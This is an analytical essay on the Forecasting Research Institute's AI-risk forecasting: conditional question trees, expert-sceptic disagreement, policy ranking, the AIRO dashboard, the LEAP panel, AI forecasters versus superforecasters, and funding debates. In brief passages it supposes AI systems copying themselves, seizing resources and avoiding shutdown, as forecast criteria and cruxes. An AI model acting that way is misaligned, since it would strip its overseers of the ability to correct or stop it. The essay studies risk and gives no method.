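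The best platform question, about success in aligning superhuman AI, scored 0.28%. "Nine times as informative" is therefore a multiple of a very small number, and even the best of the new questions would give these forecasters only about a sixteenth of the information an oracle could. The comparison also favored the new questions, because people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them and, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, the platforms are not trying to find early indicators of extinction.

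The definitions are strict. The question about rights and services resolves yes if, for example, AI systems prevent at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The one about power-seeking resolves yes only if developers try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it has done something like seizing financial accounts or copying itself. As of late 2026, none of the five deadlines has passed. The closest thing to a current reading is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of its expert panel in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and an even chance that such an event, if it occurs, would come by 2035.

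The main weakness of the 2024 study is that VOI is based on what forecasters say would change their minds. Eight people made these judgments, often quickly, about small probabilities of events many decades away. They may react differently when the events they were asked about happen, or those events may have less to do with extinction than they think. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, once questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters revise their views as they said they would. This check would not show whether the revisions were right.

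An informative event can also be hard to interpret. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI deprived people of rights or services on this scale than if it did not. A reader asked why such a warning wouldn't reduce the danger by leading governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It added that in another study, worried experts said escalating disasters with many deaths would lower their estimates, mostly because governments would respond. An official who saw a warning of this kind would need to know whether the forecasters took it as a sign of greater danger or expected it to prompt action that reduced the danger.

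### What would change the other side's mind?

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagreed sharply about AI worked together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, whom the researchers found through the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, both groups read, forecast and debated online and by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

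The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so the sceptics' arguments don't explain all of the change.

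Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or about 5%.

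Part of the reason is mathematical. A consistent forecaster cannot expect to become less worried after learning the answer. In the VOI example above, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% equals the original 25%. So if two people agree on how likely an event is, their average gap after learning the answer will be the same as before, unless one answer would make the less worried person the more worried one. A crux narrows the expected gap only if they disagree about how likely the near-term event is, and on most near-term matters these groups did not disagree enough. Several cruxes together might narrow it more, but the researchers had not asked how the answers were correlated, so they could not combine the effects.

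The two groups disagreed mainly about the longer term. Both thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group.

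This suggests that a few well-chosen forecasts may not settle the argument by 2030. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary debated whether it should embarrass the concerned group. One suggested that the group relied on theory because anyone predicting something unprecedented has to. Another agreed that this was probably why, but said that a long argument is probably a poor one if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. Governments may not need the dispute settled, however. Some sceptics said that a 1% risk was already high, and one thought it called for the same response as a 25% risk.

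### Ranking policies by the risk they remove

In the 2022 plan, the purpose of a tree is to help compare policies. Karger and colleagues propose a measure called absolute risk mitigation (ARM), which is the probability of harm without the policy minus the probability with it:

ARM = P(X | no policy) − P(X | policy)

Forecasters fill in the tree twice, once for each case, and combine the branches as before. A policy can make a dangerous branch less likely, or reduce the danger if that branch occurs. As in the COVID-19 study, forecasters assume the government adopts the policy immediately.

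The AI tree shows why the authors prefer absolute to relative reductions. A policy that halves the risk of catastrophe only if AI passes the coding test would lower the overall probability from 7.4% to 4.05%, an ARM of 3.35 percentage points. A policy that halves the risk only if AI fails the test would have an ARM of 0.35 points.

Dividing ARM by cost ranks policies by value for money. But the best policy per dollar is not always the best choice, as the paper's example of a government choosing one of three policies shows.

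| Cost | Reduction in risk | Reduction per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 point | 1 point |
| $100 million | 2 points | 0.02 points |
| $1 billion | 5 points | 0.005 points |

The cheapest policy removes by far the most risk per dollar. A government with $100 million to spend should still choose the second policy, because it removes twice as much risk in total.

People who disagree about the size of the risk from AI can still rank AI policies in the same order, for example if they all agree that one policy would halve the risk and another of the same cost would cut it by a quarter. They will still disagree about whether to spend the money on AI at all. Halving the risk lowers it by 10 percentage points for someone who puts it at 20%, but by only 0.06 points for someone who puts it at 0.12%, who might reasonably prefer to spend the money on preventing pandemics. FRI's two 2024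 studies ranked questions, not policies, so this way of comparing policies has not yet had a real test on AI.

### AIRO

Trees take a lot of work to build. McCaslin and colleagues needed more than 20 interviews to produce their 75 questions, and each additional yes-or-no event doubles the number of paths, so ten events make 1,024 paths. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) writes that it would be unreasonable to ask people for that many forecasts, but that an AI model could produce them at a somewhat higher cost.

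In September 2026 FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by AI models. According to FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests, with no more than one from each model family. At the launch they were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models forecast every week, choose their own web searches, and give short reasons and sources. The headline figure is the median of their four answers.

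The table compares AIRO's first forecasts with those of the experts on FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), who answered a similar question in May and June. Both questions define a catastrophe as the death of roughly a tenth of humanity or more. LEAP's experts also gave forecasts for two scenarios, one in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

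| AI-caused catastrophe | AIRO | LEAP experts | LEAP, slow progress | LEAP, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 2% | 10% |

AIRO's 6% forecast for 2050 is three times the experts' 2%, but close to the 5% they gave if AI progress is rapid. The difference may be that the models' forecasts assume faster AI progress than the experts expect. Those forecasts also varied widely, from 1.5% for Opus 5, which is below the expert median, to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. AIRO's figure is the median of only four models, so replacing one could move it noticeably even if nothing in the world had changed.

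AIRO makes its own conditional forecasts about capability. Each model predicts the highest score that any AI will have on the Epoch index six months later, then forecasts the probability of catastrophe if the score is higher or lower than expected. In September the median prediction for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own range, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the headline probability from 0.47% to about 0.67%. A law slowing AI down would not necessarily reduce the risk by a similar factor, since whatever speeds AI up might also make it more dangerous in other ways. The white paper published with the dashboard includes preliminary forecasts for policy scenarios, which are closer to what a government needs to know.

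### Can AI models make conditional forecasts?

AI models now roughly match superforecasters on ordinary questions, but there is much less evidence about how well they answer conditional ones. Alexander reports that in an FRI test about a year before he wrote, in November 2026, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the idea. The experts he interviewed believed the models were still worse than top superforecasters but expected gradual improvement. They were working on an experiment that should measure it better within a few months.

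In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) score forecasts of what a change would cause using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete for land and technology. They save a game at turn 60, change one thing, such as giving a civilisation 500 gold or making it a republic, and let the computer play on. Unlike history, the game can run both with and without the change. All nine models in the main comparison forecast the altered games slightly better when they took the change into account.

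A further check on another model, Claude Opus 4.5, was less reassuring. Adding an empty condition to the questions barely changed its Brier score, from 0.169 to 0.165. Telling it that a civilisation had become a republic raised the score to 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues see this as evidence that the model was responding to the change itself, not just the word "if", but it evidently drew the wrong conclusions. They call these tests demonstrations, and the models are older than those in AIRO.

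More capable models may not be better at this kind of work. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had models give a range of possible values for quantities in the same game, such as a civilisation's treasury. Models with higher scores on the Epoch index made better forecasts 30 turns ahead but worse ones 210 turns ahead. The researchers found the same reversal in records of measles outbreaks, and long-range forecasts of COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation also got worse as capability increased. The stronger models recognised accelerating growth and raised their highest estimates, then missed badly when the growth stopped. Telling the models what the numbers represented fixed the problem for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation.

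AIRO selects its models by that same index. The finding does not directly undermine the 6%, because AIRO's catastrophe forecasts are probabilities of yes-or-no events, and the more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions in the game. It gives more reason for caution about forecasts of AI capability, especially if FRI extends them beyond six months, because capability has been growing fast and could slow down.

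Other researchers have compared AI models with human experts or tested the models on past policies. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) found that in one comparison a panel of AI models came closer to a human panel's risk estimates than a second human panel did. This shows that the models can reproduce expert opinion in minutes instead of months, but not that the opinion is correct. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) describes a test in which models predicted whether an outcome would have risen, fallen or stayed much the same if a country had not adopted a policy. Past policies are useful for testing models because economists have already estimated the effects of many of them.

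In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes giving such forecasts legal force. AI evaluators would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. They would estimate, for example, the probability of a biological disaster within a set period, from one month to a year, if a model were deployed. A high enough estimate would trigger regulation. The access would give forecasters private information that outside panels lack, and the short periods would let a regulator score at least some of the forecasts. But the results so far are too weak to justify letting an AI model's conditional forecast decide whether a company may release its product.

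## What have governments been offered, and have the forecasts proved accurate and useful?

FRI offers officials forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts, forecasts commissioned for a particular decision and, increasingly, forecasts made by AI models, such as those on the AIRO dashboard. The panel, LEAP, had 339 experts when FRI launched it in November 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists, and FRI surveys them every month about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. It also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers it weights to represent the American population.

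Rosenberg uses AI's effect on the economy to illustrate the panel's purpose. Economists have great influence over policy in this area, and some AI researchers think the economists are badly mistaken. If FRI records each group's expectations now, governments can later see which group to trust. FRI also repeats questions to find out whether people have changed their minds. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the panel's eighth survey repeated, for the first time, a 2025 question about AI's impact on society by 2040.

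The tenth survey, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, was about AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's forecasts for worlds in which AI progresses slowly or rapidly by 2030.

| | Recent figure | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
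| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

If AI progressed rapidly, the median expert also expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% recently, but life satisfaction to barely change. Forecasters' written reasons may help a health ministry more than their numbers. Many doubted that drugs discovered by AI would do much to reduce these deaths in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep the death toll high.

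Some of the panel's figures need careful reading. One survey question asked experts what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of what had happened. FRI reported the result in 2025 as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But an expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, and expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%.

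### Panels and prediction markets

A government could instead consult a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Rosenberg argued in 2026 that panels suit officials better. Officials already rely on experts, and can cite an expert panel in a government report more easily than a market price. Traders also have a reason to keep their reasoning private, since publishing it gives away their advantage, whereas FRI can pay panelists to write theirs down.

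Markets are also poorly suited to distant and unlikely events. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AI causes no catastrophe by 2050 costs 97 cents. A buyer would earn about 3% in total over 24 years, less than a savings account normally pays, so few traders would bother to correct the price if it were wrong.

Rosenberg's most important point is that officials often want to know how much a safeguard would reduce a risk, and markets have no good way to pay people for answering that. Alexander notes that a market on what will follow from an event has to refund its traders if the event never happens. FRI can instead ask its panel to assume that the government adopts a policy, although it usually cannot score the answers against reality.

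### Forecasting biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's (2025) study of AI and biological risk shows what a forecast for a regulator might look like. The 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters it surveyed estimated that AI could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely, and they forecast how well safeguards would work. Rosenberg thinks forecasts could help with one safeguard, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which is meant to stop people from buying the material for a dangerous pathogen.

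Safeguards on AI models alone can remove at most the risk that AI adds. A perfect safeguard would remove half of the total risk if AI doubles it, and four-fifths if AI multiplies it by five. Screening DNA orders could do more, because it also obstructs attackers who never use AI.

Rosenberg says that superforecasters and specialists have so far tended to agree about biological and cyber risks, though not about the risk of extinction. This agreement makes the forecasts easier for officials to use. But FRI can rarely score forecasts about safeguards, so confidence in those forecasts has to come largely from the forecasters' record on other questions.

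### Checking the 2022 forecasts

The XPT provides the longest such record on AI. FRI asked its 169 participants 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (September 2025) found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Their overall records therefore give officials little help in choosing between the AI experts' 3% estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

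Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Those forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. One such miss proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, but newer forecasts have mostly underestimated AI too.

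### Have forecasters caught up since?

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP in August 2025, compared recent forecasts with what happened. The table below draws on Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The table's first two forecasts are Todd's own, and both were more optimistic than most of the panel's.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
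|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would take | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% by end of 2025 |
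| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. Alexander reports that earlier that summer, the best human and AI forecasters had put the chance of this happening within the year at 5%.

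Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. Governments may have more reason to trust the panel's forecasts of AI's near-term economic effects than its forecasts of AI's capabilities, although it is easier to be right when predicting no large change in the near term.

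These errors are correlated. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says many of his own forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who made that mistake would have been too low on mathematics, programming and revenue all at once, so the five misses may mostly reflect a single error. That makes them somewhat weaker evidence against the forecasters' general skill, but a government that relied on all five forecasts would still have been misinformed on each.

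Forecasts in another survey did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was about right on FrontierMath and on a test of AI research skills, and fairly close on two other tests. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, partly because some respondents did not extrapolate existing trends. The survey covered a single year, so errors about the trend had less time to grow.

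Rosenberg says he is underwhelmed by how accurately both typical experts and superforecasters have predicted AI capabilities. Their forecasts have often been too low, he says, with some exceptions, such as those for studies of how much AI helps people carry out a task. He thinks documenting the error is useful but would rather tell officials whom to trust, and FRI is using LEAP to identify the best forecasters of AI. Few LEAP panelists predict the sudden transformation that many AI company leaders expect, so the panel is not yet a fair test of the two views.

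### Can AI do the forecasting?

FRI also runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with people on questions about real events. The questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices and records of armed conflict, and from prediction platforms. In FRI's first results, the best models did only about as well as the median of a group of people with little or no forecasting experience.

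By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, combined several models with automated news searches. The difference between its accuracy and the superforecasters' was far from significant (p = 0.41). For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16.

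Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores on ForecastBench's index, where answering 50% to everything earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. The highest scores, 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, were still much closer to 50 than to 100. The public scored 62.8 and ordinary AI models a little over 61.

The comparison with people has a serious weakness because FRI last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024. It has to estimate statistically how they would have done on the newer questions the AI systems answered, and it acknowledges that this estimate grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

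Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result, also argues that AI systems may largely be copying market prices on ForecastBench. The benchmark shows them the current price for questions taken from prediction platforms. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites FRI's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line*, an independent analysis, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. This matters to governments because an AI system forecasting the effects of a draft law would have no market price to copy.

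Metaculus, a forecasting platform, makes a more direct comparison by having professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

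*FutureEval Spring Results* gave a 95% confidence interval for the spring that ran from a human lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37, so either side could have had a modest lead. Still, bots that lost heavily in mid-2025 now roughly match professionals on ordinary questions.

### Cheaper and faster forecasts

Alexander writes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper and faster, so a $5,000 question would cost less than $50. An official could then ask the exact question a decision depends on, ask it again after each amendment to a bill, and request a detailed explanation every time. Officials could also supply confidential documents, which Rosenberg says decision-makers particularly want. And because AI models can make thousands of forecasts, researchers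 can measure their accuracy sooner than a human panel's.

Using AI forecasters saves the most on the kinds of questions where there is the least evidence that they are accurate. Like people, they have underestimated AI progress, and they have done worse on conditional questions, which policy usually depends on. Errors are also easier to miss when a forecast arrives in minutes with a fluent explanation.

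Officials who only read an AI's forecast may also miss the benefits of making their own. Harford argues that forecasting is often valuable because it makes experts and decision-makers think through the possibilities together, and he cites research by Tetlock and others finding that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. A ministry could keep some of these benefits by having its staff make their own forecasts before they see the AI's.

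### Who uses FRI's forecasts?

The public evidence of use is mainly citations. Rosenberg points to those in the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index (a yearly survey of the field) and publications by RAND, an American policy research organisation. They show that people who write for policymakers take FRI's work seriously, but not that it changed any government's decision.

The best-documented case of forecasting influencing a decision involves a charitable funder. In the XPT, forecasters expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years, and their disagreements about AI's impact did not depend much on those tests. Rosenberg says this finding partly inspired Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to invite proposals for better tests, and that FRI heard it had played a role. The funder's public account of the programme cites the XPT. This is encouraging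 because forecasters who underestimated AI still identified a real weakness in how researchers measure it. But Coefficient Giving has funded FRI's research, so it was a more receptive audience than most governments would be.

FRI describes more important uses that outsiders cannot check. According to Rosenberg, it has advised senior American national security officials and informed research at government agencies in the United States and Britain. He also says it has influenced decisions about AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will adopt as its models become more capable. He says confidentiality prevents FRI from giving many details. The claims may well be true, but the public cannot tell from them which forecast changed which decision, or whether the decision improved.

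FRI has also given presentations to the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the cost of legislation; the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models; and Britain's technology department. These contacts are useful for an organisation that wants to inform AI policy, but they are not evidence that it has influenced policy. Alexander thinks it is hard to convince politicians to take forecasts seriously at all.

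### Has the money been well spent?

In 2026 a forecaster who once ranked first on Manifold, a prediction platform, urged donors in the effective altruism movement to stop funding forecasting. The critic estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it, including tens of millions on FRI, and said they could point to very few better decisions as a result. The critic contrasted this with charities that distribute mosquito nets, which can count lives saved, and animal welfare campaigns, which can count hens freed from cages. Forecasting's supporters, the critic argued, had started with a tool they enjoyed using and looked for problems to solve with it. The critic also argued that if forecasts were valuable, more of the money would go to teams answering important questions and less to platforms and software.

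Rosenberg replied that forecasting resembles the work of think tanks and organisations that publish data, whose benefits are real but spread thinly over many readers. He argued that governments and donors spend billions of dollars on AI policy, so it is reasonable to spend a small fraction of that on finding out whose expectations are right. He agreed with many of the criticisms and said that forecasting's impact had fallen far short of his hopes. But he noted that most efforts to make forecasts useful to decision-makers are only a few years old.

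The critic was not persuaded, replying that diffuse benefits are difficult but not impossible to measure. FRI could estimate how much a changed decision was worth and how much more likely its forecasts had made the change. If a better safeguard is worth $1 billion and a forecast makes a government two percentage points more likely to adopt it, the forecast is worth $20 million, which would cover a good part of FRI's funding. If the true increase is a tenth of a point, the forecast is worth $1 million. The critic doubted that people can estimate such small percentages well, which is a problem for this method too. The critic also offered to examine the private cases under a confidentiality agreement.

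Others in the debate said that forecasts can be used without doing good. One suggested that FRI might have made companies' safety policies worse if superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk had reassured the companies. Rosenberg answered that FRI's work in this area had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists largely agree. Another participant thought that donors had paid too much for accuracy and too little for getting decision-makers to use the results, since no important institution would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one. That seems right for small refinements, but the forecasts of AI's mathematical ability were wrong by much more than two percentage points.

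Rosenberg accepted that saying a forecast informed a decision does not prove the forecast helped, and said he was uncertain whether the work would have enough impact in future. For now, FRI shares details of its confidential cases mainly with its funders, who judge their value. This gives the funders some check on their own spending, but a government considering the same service lacks the evidence it would most want.
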